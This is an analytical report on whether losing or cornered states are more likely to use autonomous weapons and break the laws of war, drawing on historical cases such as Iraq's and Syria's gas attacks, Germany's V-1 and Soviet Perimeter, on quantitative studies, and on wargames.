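Automatic defences can have a similar effect, because a captain who trusts the ship's guns to stop a missile has less reason to strike first. Israel's experience in November 2012 suggests the same, although operators supervise its Iron Dome system. Iron Dome shot down most of the rockets it engaged, and the government ended an eight-day air campaign without the ground invasion for which it had called up reservists. Diplomatic pressure also played a part, but fewer deaths at home made it easier for the government to hold off invading.

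Much therefore depends on what a machine is allowed to do in those first seconds. A gun that can only hit incoming missiles gives its government time, but a system that also fires at the launcher across a border may commit its government to a wider war. Altmann and Sauer note that some automatic systems already fire back at the source of an attack.

This danger is greater when the side using autonomous weapons is losing. The enemy has destroyed some of its radars, so warnings come later, and many of its experienced operators may be dead or at the front. The losing side may also be running out of interceptors, and an army that can no longer shoot down missiles has a strong reason to let its drones attack the launchers.

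### Systems that nobody has tested together

In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the rising price and worked out the rules. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.27 times the first's, perhaps because the seller had no copy and planned to buy the competitor's if anyone ordered one. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent every round until one of the sellers intervened.

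Altmann and Sauer use this case to explain how autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis against the wishes of both governments. In a military version, two countries might patrol a disputed border with drones programmed to answer any approach by moving closer, in slightly greater numbers than the other side has sent. Either rule could be a sensible deterrent against a human opponent, but together they would bring every drone in the area to the same place within minutes, where a single false alarm could start a battle.

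The two countries can't test for this beforehand, because neither will lend its software to the other. Experience may not help much either, because armies keep replacing the software, and what they learn from one encounter may not apply to the next version. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable weapon would be easy for an enemy to exploit, so armies also have a reason to keep their systems somewhat unpredictable.

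Stock exchanges can interrupt such loops by pausing trading. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading halted the fall. An exchange can stop trading for everyone at once, but no one has that authority over two opposing armies. Either army could program its own drones to stop after a certain number of shots and wait for human instructions, but it would risk the enemy's drones continuing to shoot.

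Altmann and Sauer concede that none of this would happen against an opponent that has no autonomous weapons. The argument is also weaker during a war than before one. If two groups of drones destroy each other over a front line where thousands of shells land every day, their governments may not notice, and any surviving drones soon run out of power.

For a losing state, the danger is greatest away from the main front. Such a state has less time to test its software, and may send out a new version every few weeks to get around the enemy's latest jamming. This makes its weapons more likely to interact badly with other autonomous systems. Over the trenches it would lose some drones that way, but along the border of a country still deciding whether to join the war, the same interaction could bring that country in.

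### A fault that looks like an order

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to a paper on The Forge, an Australian defence website, the ship's automated Aegis system made an error that Iran took for a deliberate attack. The US Navy's investigation blamed human error, finding that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing while the crew, under great stress, believed it was diving towards them. Iran's leaders could not have known this at the time. Khomeini called the shooting a massacre and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America.

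Yet the war did not widen. Iran was losing to Iraq, and Khomeini accepted a ceasefire within three weeks. Some Iranian leaders seem to have thought the shooting meant the United States was about to enter the war on Iraq's side, which may have helped persuade them to stop. Fear can lead a government that mistakes an accident for a deliberate attack to settle rather than escalate.

Autonomous weapons would make such an accident harder to explain. Horowitz notes that outsiders cannot see how much autonomy a weapon has, and that it is hard to show that a software failure was an accident. In one of Leys's scenarios, an American drone attacks a Chinese radar and both are destroyed, along with the logs that might have shown why the drone attacked. Even if a recorder survived, the government would have to show the enemy how its weapons work to prove the attack was an accident.

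Without proof of whether a drone strike was deliberate, the victim has to judge by motive. If faults send a drone into a neutral country once a year, and a secure government would order such a strike once in ten years, the neighbour should put the chance that any given strike was deliberate at about 9 per cent. If it believes a desperate government would order one every year, the chance rises to 50 per cent. But if the desperate government also flies ten times as many drones, it will have ten times as many faults, and the chance falls back to 9 per cent. The neighbour is then hit eleven times a year, and may stop caring whether the strikes are deliberate.

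The best counterargument is that a victim who wants to avoid war can accept a weak excuse for an accident, as Turkey's allies could in Leys's example of the jet. If so, an accident is dangerous mainly when the victim already leans towards fighting.

An accidental attack by an autonomous weapon is also more likely to be mistaken for a deliberate one when the weapon's owner is losing. Its enemies and neighbours expect it to do something desperate, with some reason. It may also have lied about earlier attacks, which would make its denials harder to believe, and the officials who would have to explain the accident may be hiding in a bunker with poor communications.

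### Attacks that put no soldiers at risk

A leader who sends pilots into danger may have to explain their deaths to the public. Using drones instead avoids those deaths, so leaders may order attacks that they would otherwise have rejected. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, expect that strong countries will find it easier to invade weak ones, and that countries of similar strength will fight more small clashes, some of which will grow. They expect this even if autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. The problem gets worse as the weapons improve, because a more capable drone replaces more soldiers.

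Johnson adds that a government can use drones for a series of small attacks, each too minor to justify a major response. It tests how much its opponent will tolerate, and may discover the limit only after crossing it.

The real cases in the paper on The Forge all involve remotely piloted drones. In one, on 10 February 2018, an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus before Russia helped to end the exchange. The paper argues that Iran would not have dared to send a crewed aircraft, which is plausible but a guess about what Iranian commanders were thinking. The case also shows the difference a crew makes, since Israel's heaviest strikes came after it lost the F-16.

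The second case better supports the opposite view. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump ordered air strikes but called them off at the last moment, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States carried out cyber attacks instead. Trump would have found it much harder to hold back if an American crew had died.

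Leys concludes that uncrewed patrols could make crises "more likely but less dangerous". Whether the total risk of war rises or falls depends on the size of each effect. If such patrols cause four times as many incidents and each is a third as likely to lead to war, the total risk rises by about a third, but if each is a tenth as likely, it falls by more than half.

For a losing state, autonomous weapons may encourage new attacks more by making up for a shortage of people than by avoiding casualties that the public would dislike. A government that has already lost a hundred thousand soldiers may be holding back because it has few pilots left, not because a few might die. Long-range drones would still let it attack ports and refineries, including some in countries that supply its enemy.

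An enemy's autonomous weapons can also push a losing state to widen the war, even if that state has none. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that a country facing such weapons cannot deter its enemy by killing soldiers, and may turn to terrorism, assassinations and attacks on civilians instead.

### Fear of losing the force or the link

A government that expects the enemy to destroy its weapons, or to cut it off from them, can use them early or decide in advance when to use them. Either choice makes it less likely to be left helpless but more likely to start a battle by mistake.

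The fear is most serious with nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer describe how swarms of small drones could attack the antennas, sensors and air intakes on which nuclear forces depend. Even if the attacker doubted that this would disarm its opponent, the opponent might not feel safe. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect a country to accept riskier automation the more it fears for its second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as countries that might be tempted to do so.

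The Soviet Union faced this problem in the early 1980s. Its leaders feared decapitation, a surprise attack that would kill them before they could order retaliation, and American missiles newly based in West Germany seemed able to reach them within minutes. Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter. According to most of the accounts Horowitz draws on, it would try to contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders, then fire rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the order to attack the United States.

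Experts disagree about how much of the system was automated and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. But the basic idea was pre-delegation. The leaders gave their permission in peacetime, and after an attack the system would treat their silence as confirmation.

Perimeter may have made a mistaken war less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later argued that it removed the pressure to launch immediately after a warning. A leader who was unsure about a radar signal could switch the system on and wait, knowing somebody would retaliate if the missiles were real. The alternative was to launch on warning, before the first enemy warhead landed, in which case a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Perimeter was still a poor deterrent because the Soviet Union kept it secret. The American researcher Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993.

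A losing war would make a system like this less safe, because conventional bombing can also destroy headquarters and cut cables. One of the two conditions for launch, silence from the General Staff, might then be met for weeks, leaving only the attack sensors to prevent a mistaken launch. The risk is higher if a country uses the same communications for its nuclear and conventional forces, because an enemy could cut off the nuclear forces without meaning to.

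Interest in such systems extends beyond weak or losing countries. In 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents their case alongside the objections, including the lack of real data on nuclear attacks for training the software. It would have to be trained on simulated attacks, which might differ from a real one.

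Horowitz gives several reasons to doubt that governments will take this path. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and armed forces want weapons they can rely on and control. War plans already allow for conventional defeat, so a rapid defeat need not cause panic over the nuclear forces. Those forces are also harder to destroy than the argument implies. An attacker would have to find all of a country's mobile missile launchers at once and hit them before they move, and small underwater drones lack the power to follow submarines for long. Horowitz admits that Russia is a large exception. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon.

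These reasons are convincing for a country with a large arsenal. Russia could lose a conventional war without losing its missile submarines, so it would have little need to automate its retaliation. A country with a few dozen warheads near the front would have much more to fear, and so might a cornered regime. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that automation could let a small group of trusted people keep control of nuclear forces, which would appeal to rulers who expect a coup.

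Horowitz also thinks that a new technology is most dangerous early on, when people trust it more than they should. After some accidents they tend to trust it too little, and with experience their expectations become more accurate. A losing army might adopt autonomous weapons during the first stage because it cannot wait. But it would learn faster than any peacetime army, and crews who watch their drones miss every day are unlikely to think them infallible. Ministers far from the front are more likely to trust the weapons too much, particularly if their generals are afraid to report failures.

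### Weapons that cannot be called back

With conventional weapons, pre-delegation can be as simple as a setting that lets drones choose their own targets once they lose their radio link. A losing army is likely to use that setting more often, because the enemy is destroying its control stations. The army may also set larger search areas and accept less certain identifications, since its scouts can no longer tell it exactly where the enemy is.

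How long a weapon is authorized to attack matters a great deal. A small drone with a forty-minute battery can do terrible harm by mistake, but only until the battery runs out. An underwater weapon that waits for passing ships may stay authorized to attack for weeks or months, long after the reasons for authorizing it have disappeared.

Some proposals would deliberately make autonomous weapons impossible to recall. Leys discusses an idea from the researcher Straub for a swarm that could not communicate with its commanders. Nobody could threaten or persuade the commanders into calling it off, so it might deter an attack as nuclear weapons did during the Cold War. Leys considers a similar scheme for Korea, in which American machines would attack automatically if enough North Korean troops crossed the border, and warns that a computer error or a large military exercise could set them off.

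Straub compares such a swarm to the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting after 1945 because they did not know or believe that the war was over. One of them, Hiroo Onoda, held out in the Philippine jungle until 1974. Leys points out that these soldiers were too weak to threaten the peace, so the United States could still trust Japan's surrender. Weapons that can sink a warship could threaten the peace, which would make a surrender harder to trust. Leys draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's principle that a threat works only if the other side believes the attacks will stop once it gives in.

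A losing government has more need than a winning one to convince its enemy that it can stop its attacks, because it may have little territory left to trade. If it has deployed autonomous submarines in a strait and cannot contact them, it would have to tell the enemy where they are, help hunt them down, or ask for a ceasefire that begins only when their batteries run out.

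## What past wars show about losing states and forbidden weapons

Many losing states have had access to a forbidden weapon or tactic, and historians know a good deal about what they did. No comparable record exists yet for autonomous weapons, so the closest evidence is how states treated older rules, such as those protecting civilians and prisoners or banning poison gas. Political scientists have counted how often states broke these rules in wars with other states. Some link attacks on civilians to long wars with heavy losses. Others find that states that break a rule usually do so early, often before anyone is losing.

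### Attacks on civilians in long wars

Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, examined wars between states from 1816 to 2003 to explain why governments deliberately attack civilians. Such attacks were more likely in long, costly wars of attrition and when a government planned to annex enemy land. Downes calls the motive in a war of attrition desperation. A government that loses thousands of soldiers every month without a breakthrough wants to win and to stop the losses, and may hope that starving or bombing enemy civilians will do both. Downes's dataset covers 100 wars and records civilian targeting by each government as a yes or no, according to the Duck of Minerva blog post *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009).

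A government can be desperate in this sense without losing. Downes's case study is the British naval blockade of Germany in the First World War, which Britain won. The blockade helped cause hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths. Elected governments may feel the pressure more strongly because the soldiers who die are their voters. Downes found in *Restraint or Propellant?* that democracies were more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 civilians. *Targeting Civilians in War* contrasts desperate wars with the American-led campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, when democracies could win without targeting civilians because they quickly defeated a much weaker enemy.

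*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) estimated how many civilians each side killed on purpose in all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. The number was higher in long wars, wars of attrition, wars against guerrillas and wars for expansive aims. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed no fewer civilians than states that had not, even when they were democracies or when both sides had signed.

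The result for long wars is weaker evidence of desperation than it seems, because civilian deaths accumulate even if an army never becomes more willing to kill. An army that steadily kills 1,000 civilians a month will have killed 6,000 after six months and 36,000 after three years. A war's length doesn't explain the result for wars of attrition as easily, but that result is also weak evidence of who was losing, since both sides usually suffer heavily in such wars.

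Appel and Prorok (2019), in *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, argue that treaties may still restrain a government through its allies and trading partners. They expect it to kill fewer civilians when most of these states have ratified treaties that prohibit such killing, because it fears they will punish it. A losing state that depends on foreign ammunition would have more to fear than one that has already lost its allies and trading partners.

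### When states first break a rule

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), Morrow split each war into pairs of opposing states and scored both states in nine areas of law, such as the treatment of prisoners and the use of chemical weapons. Each score combines how serious a state's breaches were with how often it committed them. The data cover wars from the Boxer Rebellion in 1899 to the Gulf War in 1991, according to *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's later book.

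| Study | Period | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downes | 1816–2003 | whether each government targeted civilians | more likely in wars of attrition and wars to annex land |
| Valentino and colleagues | 1900–2003 | number of civilians each side killed on purpose | higher in long, attritional, anti-guerrilla and expansionist wars; no effect of treaties |
| Morrow | 1899–1991 | seriousness and frequency of breaches in nine areas of law | fewer when both sides have ratified; fewest for chemical weapons |

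Morrow also recorded when each side first broke a rule. A draft of the book's main chapters, which New York University's law school circulated in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), estimates that the daily risk of a first breach falls by more than a third in the first ten days of a war and to an eighth of its original level within a year. About 15 per cent of sides break a given rule within a month, over 30 per cent within six months and over half within two years. Although the daily risk falls, roughly four in ten of the first breaches in the first two years come after the first six months.

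The average risk of breaking a rule can also fall while individual armies grow more tempted to break it. Suppose 50 reckless armies each have a 50 per cent chance of breaking a rule every month, while 50 careful armies each have a 2 per cent chance in the first month, 4 per cent in the second and 6 per cent in the third. By the third month, the average risk among armies that have not yet broken the rule has fallen from 26 per cent to about 15 per cent, because most of the reckless ones have dropped out of the count. Yet the risk for each careful army has tripled. Morrow's figures are adjusted for differences such as regime type and power, but probably not for everything that makes one government more reckless than another.

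Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, a technical supplement to the draft, finds that the risk of first use of chemical weapons peaks about a year into a war rather than early on. Many of the cases come from the First World War, whose main powers had fought for most of a year before using gas in 1915. A government has to develop a new weapon before it can use it, and may start only when its existing weapons have failed.

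### Nine late breaches

To test whether losing states abandon rules at the last moment, Morrow looked for every case in which a side was the first to break a rule after at least a year of war and then broke it repeatedly or on a large scale. The IILJ draft lists only nine. In two, the side that broke the rule had the military advantage but was not clearly winning. Iraq was at a disadvantage when it used gas against Iran in 1983, and Serbia was clearly losing in 1915. In the other five, neither side was winning.

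Serbia's case does not look like a gamble. As its army retreated over the Albanian mountains at the start of winter, it forced about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners to march along, and many of them died. Of the nine cases, six concern prisoners, two concern civilians, and only Iraq's involves a weapon.

The list also leaves out some of the most desperate decisions, because Morrow counted only first breaches. Germany's 1917 decision to resume unrestricted submarine warfare could not appear on it, because Germany had already sunk merchant ships without warning in 1915. Similarly, if an army killed a few prisoners in the first week of a war and thousands in the last, the list would omit the later killings.

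Morrow has a theoretical reason to expect late breaches from winners. In the model in *Modeling Minutia*, two states fight one battle after another, and each victory moves the front one step towards total victory for the winner. Breaking a rule costs a state d and raises its chance of winning the next battle by r. The state breaks the rule if

r × [V(k + 1) − V(k − 1)] > d

where k is the position of the front, and the two values of V show how much the war would be worth to the state after winning or losing the next battle. Suppose that winning the whole war is worth 1, and that gas raises the chance of winning a battle by 10 percentage points at a cost of 0.03. A state close to victory expects 0.9 if it wins the next battle and 0.5 if it loses. Gas is then worth 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to it, so it uses gas. A state close to defeat expects 0.10 or 0.02, so gas is worth only 0.008 and it holds back.

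The losing state in this model can stop fighting, give up what the war was about and lose nothing more. A ruler who expects to be executed after surrendering doesn't have that option, which is why Goemans and Fey's model, in which leaders care only about keeping office, predicts the opposite. Morrow concedes in the IILJ draft that a leader near defeat might break a rule because he is unlikely to survive long enough to face anyone's anger. The disagreement is over whether a losing state's conduct depends on the country's interests or the ruler's, and nine cases cannot settle it.

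### Do losing states break more rules?

Morrow's regressions at first seem to support the common belief that losers behave worse. States that lost their wars broke more rules than other states, and the difference was greatest for weak states. In the main regression, losing adds about 0.4 to the index of breaches for a state with a fifth of the two sides' combined strength, about 0.2 for an evenly matched state, and almost nothing for a state with four-fifths. These effects are modest, since the index is about 1.5 higher for the rules on civilians than for those on chemical weapons.

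However, "lost" here refers to how the war ended, and the state may have been winning when it broke the rule. Germany counts as a loser because it surrendered in 1945, but it began mistreating Soviet prisoners on 22 June 1941, the first day of an invasion it expected to win within months. The regression therefore shows only that states that go on to lose break more rules, which could be because reckless governments both break rules and start wars they cannot win.

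The timing of first breaches also suggests that losers do not break rules mainly out of desperation. If they did, one would expect their first breaches to come later. Losing makes no clear difference to when the weakest states first break a rule, but stronger states break rules sooner when they are losers. The coefficients imply that a loser evenly matched with its enemy first breaks a rule about a third earlier than a similar state that did not lose.

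The studies can all be right because they measure different things. Suppose an army shells a town in the first week of a war, fights in trenches for three years, and then destroys several cities from the air. Morrow's timing data would show a breach in the first week. Downes would record that the government targeted civilians, and Valentino and colleagues would count the deaths, most of which came at the end. Desperation could have caused most of the killing without causing the first breach.

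The second kind of change may matter more for autonomous weapons. Many governments already own weapons that can attack without human approval, and the first such attack may come early in a war and kill few people. A losing government could later use the same weapons across a whole front, or near a neutral border, and a record of first breaches would not show that change.

### What treaties seem to change

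The studies also disagree less about treaties than they appear to. Valentino and colleagues examined only the killing of civilians, where Morrow found the worst compliance. In the IILJ draft, at least one side broke the rules on civilians in 88 of 90 pairs of opposing sides, but at least one side used chemical or biological weapons in only 23 of 102 pairs.

Morrow attributes the difference to who can break the rule. Any armed soldier can kill a civilian, but soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it. When a few soldiers kill prisoners against orders, the other side may mistake this for policy and respond in kind, and both sides then stop taking prisoners. Gas attacks are easier to interpret because the enemy knows someone senior approved them.

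Compliance with the ban on chemical weapons looks good partly because of how Morrow counted. Morrow's draft treats every state as able to make chemical weapons, including states that had none, and treats a state as fully compliant if there is no report that it used them. Some of the 79 pairs in which neither side used gas therefore reflect a lack of gas as much as respect for the law.

The benefit of ratification is also less certain than Morrow's summary suggests. In areas of law where individual soldiers have little scope for breaches, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of pairs where both had ratified the relevant treaty and 37 per cent of pairs where neither had. But the second group includes every case of aerial bombing, for which no treaty has ever entered into force. Without those cases, its rate of full compliance rises to about 62 per cent, and the advantage of ratification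 disappears. Morrow's case for ratification therefore depends on the regressions, which adjust for the area of law and the enemy's behaviour.

Those regressions suggest that treaties work mainly through retaliation. When both sides have ratified, each responds more strongly to the other's breaches, and the threat of a response deters some breaches. After one side breaks a rule, the other has nearly a five-sixths chance of breaking it within five days. Retaliation usually stays within the same area of law. On the eastern front in the Second World War, for example, more than half of the Soviet soldiers Germany captured died in its camps, according to Chilton, yet neither side regularly used gas on the battlefield.

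### Saddam Hussein's three choices

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. By the summer of 1982 Iran had retaken most of the land it had lost and crossed into Iraq. Both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. In 1983 Iraqi forces used mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, and in 1984 they used tabun, a nerve agent that stops the victim's breathing. Gas worked well against Iranian attacks, which often involved large groups of lightly protected infantry.

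The IILJ draft calls Iraq's use of gas against Iran the case that best fits a losing state breaking a rule to avoid defeat, but adds that the fighting was still close to the border and Iraq was in no danger of collapse. Iraq also kept using gas after its position improved. It used gas on a larger scale in 1988, when its army was back on the attack, and that March it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in the town of Halabja. Pressure may explain why Iraq started, but success and weak foreign protests better explain why it continued. In 1984, for example, after UN experts had confirmed the use of gas, the Security Council condemned it without naming Iraq.

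In early 1991 Saddam Hussein was losing another war, to an American-led coalition that was driving his army out of Kuwait. He still had chemical weapons but did not use them. The United States had nuclear weapons, and President George H. W. Bush had warned him in writing of terrible consequences. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that commanders had advance authority to fire missiles with chemical and biological warheads if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. This pre-delegation carried the same risk of a mistaken launch as the Soviet Perimeter system would in a losing war.

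The coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, but within days revolts spread across much of Iraq and put Saddam's rule in greater danger than the war had. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of inspectors, reported in 2004 that Iraqi helicopters had dropped bombs filled with sarin, another nerve agent, on rebels near Karbala. Officials had rejected mustard gas because it was too easy to detect. Saddam had refrained from using gas on an army that could destroy him, but within a few weeks he used it on rebels who could not retaliate.

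### Chemical attacks in Syria

Syria's war began as an uprising in 2011, so it falls outside all three datasets, which cover only wars between states. Chilton criticizes Morrow's data for this limit, because most recent wars have taken place within countries. This is a serious gap for the study of cornered regimes, since a ruler fighting rebels usually has more to fear personally than one who loses a war abroad.

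The most deadly attack came on 21 August 2013, when rockets carrying sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people. Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility, but the United States and its allies blamed it and threatened air strikes. Russia then helped arrange a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. From 2014, government helicopters dropped chlorine, which Syria could keep because industry uses it to treat water and make plastics.

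The attacks continued after the war turned in Assad's favour. His forces retook Aleppo in December 2016, used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and dropped chlorine on Douma a year later. The rebels in Douma almost immediately agreed to leave. This fits Morrow's theory, in which a winning side breaks a rule to force a surrender, better than the theory of desperation.

Assad's fall is the clearest case of a cornered regime not using a forbidden weapon. Rebels took Aleppo at the end of November 2024 and Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Russia. International inspectors had long suspected that Syria was hiding chemical weapons, but there was no confirmed chemical attack during the rebels' final advance. The collapse of Assad's army or his ability to flee might explain the restraint without any respect for the treaty banning chemical weapons.

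### Germany's flying bombs and unused nerve gas

On 13 June 1944, a week after the Allied landings in Normandy, Germany launched its first V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead of about 850 kilograms. A gyroscope and a compass kept it on course, and a propeller on the nose measured the distance flown and triggered the dive. The V-1 was not an autonomous weapon, because people chose the target city, but nobody could correct or recall it after launch. It could not reliably hit anything smaller than a large city. V-1s killed about 6,000 people in Britain.

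No treaty in force specifically banned weapons like the V-1 flying bomb. The V-1 was also cheap compared with a bomber and put no aircrew at risk, which mattered to an air force that was running out of trained pilots and fuel. But the air force had approved the project in June 1942, when German armies were still advancing in Russia. Defeat may have made Germany more eager to use the V-1, but Germany decided to develop it while it still expected to win.

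V-1 attacks also led the winning side to consider breaking a rule. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to assess whether using poison gas against Germany would benefit Britain. They advised against it and he dropped the idea. In 1940, when Britain was in danger of defeat, he had also been ready to use gas on German troops if they landed on British beaches.

Germany meanwhile had a far deadlier weapon that it never used in battle. Chemists at the company IG Farben had discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936, and a plant at Dyhernfurth, near present-day Wrocław in Poland, made about 12,000 tonnes of it during the war. The Allies had no nerve agents and did not know about Germany's. When the Red Army reached Dyhernfurth in early 1945, German troops briefly retook the plant so that technicians could get rid of the tabun left in its tanks. Hitler did not order its use even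 with Soviet forces on German soil.

### Why some losing governments held back

| Case | Government's position | Enemy's means of retaliation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq against Iran, 1983 | under pressure | weak | used mustard gas |
| Iraq against the coalition, 1991 | losing | nuclear weapons | used no gas |
| Iraq against rebels, 1991 | cornered | almost none | used sarin |
| Syria against rebels, 2013 | under pressure | weak, but foreign threats | used sarin |
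| Syria against rebels, 2017–18 | winning | weak, but some foreign air strikes | used sarin and chlorine |
| Syria against rebels, 2024 | collapsing | weak | no confirmed use |
| Germany's V-1, 1944 | losing | already bombing German cities | used it |
| Germany's nerve gas, 1944–45 | losing | mustard gas and control of the air | did not use it |

Fear of retaliation explains most of the cases in the table. It also fits an earlier case in the IILJ draft, in which Japan used gas against China from 1937 because China had none to use in return. Germany's fear rested partly on a mistake by Otto Ambros, a chemist at IG Farben, who told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. But Germany had little more to fear from using the V-1, because the Allies were already bombing its cities as hard as they could.

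Deterrence explains less well why Hitler did not use gas in the last weeks of the war. On 19 March 1945 he ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and railways, so he was no longer trying to spare the population. The threat of gas attacks on German cities should not have mattered much to him by then. Something else must have held him back, or Germany must have lacked the means to carry out an order to use gas.

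Gas might not have helped Germany. An army retreating through its own towns would have poisoned its own civilians, and Germany was short of aircraft and fuel to deliver the gas elsewhere. This explanation is convincing for 1945 but less so for June 1944. The American general Omar Bradley later wrote that even a little gas on Omaha Beach could have cost his troops their foothold in Normandy. Germany's commanders passed up a chance that might have changed the war, though the Allies could have replied with gas attacks on dozens of German cities.

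Some scholars, most prominently the political scientist Richard Price, think a moral taboo against gas restrained states. Germany's restraint on the battlefield is hard to explain this way, because the same government murdered millions of people, mostly Jews, with gas in its camps. A taboo could still have worked indirectly, because armies that regarded gas as disreputable had invested less in training with it, so their officers had few plans that relied on it. The taboo may also have influenced how the Iraqi and Syrian governments broke it. Both tried to hide or deny gas attacks on their own people, and Syria's later use of chlorine made its attacks easier to deny.

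There is little evidence that disobedience prevented the use of gas. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, told the Nuremberg court that sensible officers had thought gas warfare insane and that he had stopped gas production, but he had good reason to exaggerate because he was on trial for his life. Hitler seems never to have ordered a gas attack, so officers probably had no such order to refuse. Officials did obstruct his demolition order of March 1945, which suggests that some might also have obstructed an order to use gas.

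Soldiers' obedience may depend on how the war is going. Keels and Greig (2023), in *Fair-Weather Abusers?*, argue that a government's violence against civilians in a civil war depends partly on how its soldiers view rebel gains, because leaders have to persuade those soldiers to take part. A soldier who expects the rebels to win soon may fear being put on trial or having to live among the victims' families.

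### A weapon that is new, cheap and legal

Restrictions on autonomous weapons may not be obeyed as well as the ban on gas has been. Soldiers at the front could not make tabun, but a drone crew may be able to switch off the requirement for human approval by changing a setting. If so, their record might look more like that of the rules on treating prisoners, which individual soldiers can break. A government could prevent this by buying drones without the setting, though a losing army's technicians could write the software themselves.

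It would also be hard to deter the use of autonomous weapons by threatening retaliation. Survivors of a gas attack know that gas was used, but the crew of a vehicle hit by a drone cannot tell whether an operator approved the strike. An army that wrongly suspects its enemy of using autonomous weapons may start using them itself. And a threat to respond in kind deters a government only if it would be worse off when both sides used the weapon. Two armies that both face jamming and a shortage of pilots might each prefer that both use autonomous drones.

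Aerial bombing may be a better comparison for autonomous weapons than gas, because it was also new, useful and not covered by any specific treaty in force. Morrow judged it by a 1938 draft convention that nobody signed, and at least one side broke that standard in 60 of 80 pairs of warring states. Democracies carried out most of the large campaigns. Morrow finds that democracies break fewer rules than other states when they have ratified a treaty and more when they have not, even when bombing is excluded. A losing democracy might therefore adopt an unregulated weapon more quickly than its general respect for law would suggest. But bombers were expensive, and many of the states in the data had few or none.

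Chlorine is closer than sarin to drones in price and supply. Inspectors could remove Syria's ingredients for sarin, but they could not remove all the chlorine from a country, because it is an ordinary industrial chemical. The cameras, motors and recognition software used in drones have even more civilian uses. None of the three datasets measures how the cost of a weapon affects a losing state's choice, and for most of the period they cover, the weapons that could change a war needed large factories or fleets.

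A government can also avoid a rule legally by leaving the treaty, as several of Russia's neighbours moved to do with the mine ban in 2025, while still at peace. If they laid mines after leaving, this would not count as a breach in Morrow's data, because the treaty would no longer bind them.

Restraint with autonomous weapons may be especially hard to study. Allied troops found shells full of the nerve agent tabun in German depots in 1945, so investigators knew that Germany had chosen not to use them and could ask officials why. Suppose a losing army has drones that can attack on their own but keeps a person in charge of each strike. The drones it leaves behind may look the same as those of an army that let them attack without human control.

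## What wargames, AI simulations and survey experiments found

Researchers can run the same crisis several times and change one detail, such as whether an aircraft has a crew, which nobody can do with a real war. They can also record the arguments behind each decision. But most of these researchers were studying other questions, so only a few of their experiments include a losing side.

### Players close to defeat

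The closest test of how human players behave on a losing side comes from fifteen wargames about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Cancian et al. (2024) found in *Confronting Armageddon* that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when a team playing China was both losing and cornered, because it saw its invasion heading for a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. They describe the danger as gambling for resurrection, meaning that China might use nuclear weapons to rescue a failing invasion. They found that American diplomacy did much more than nuclear brinkmanship to dissuade China from doing so.

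However, the organisers did not randomly assign teams to losing positions, so players' boldness could explain part of the pattern. A bold player might land too many troops too early, get into trouble, and also be more willing than others to consider a nuclear strike. The organisers could rule this out by randomly assigning teams to start in either a failing or a successful invasion.

The Taiwan games also concerned nuclear weapons. Letting drones attack without human approval is much less visible than a nuclear strike, so a team under the same pressure might do it sooner, but the games did not test this.

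RAND, an American research institute, included autonomous weapons in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and crewed systems seemed to deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. RAND called the study exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often any of this would happen. None of the study's main findings concerns a player who was losing. But the game suggests that a losing government, which often wants to look determined, may loosen control over its weapons for that reason as well as because of jamming or a shortage of pilots.

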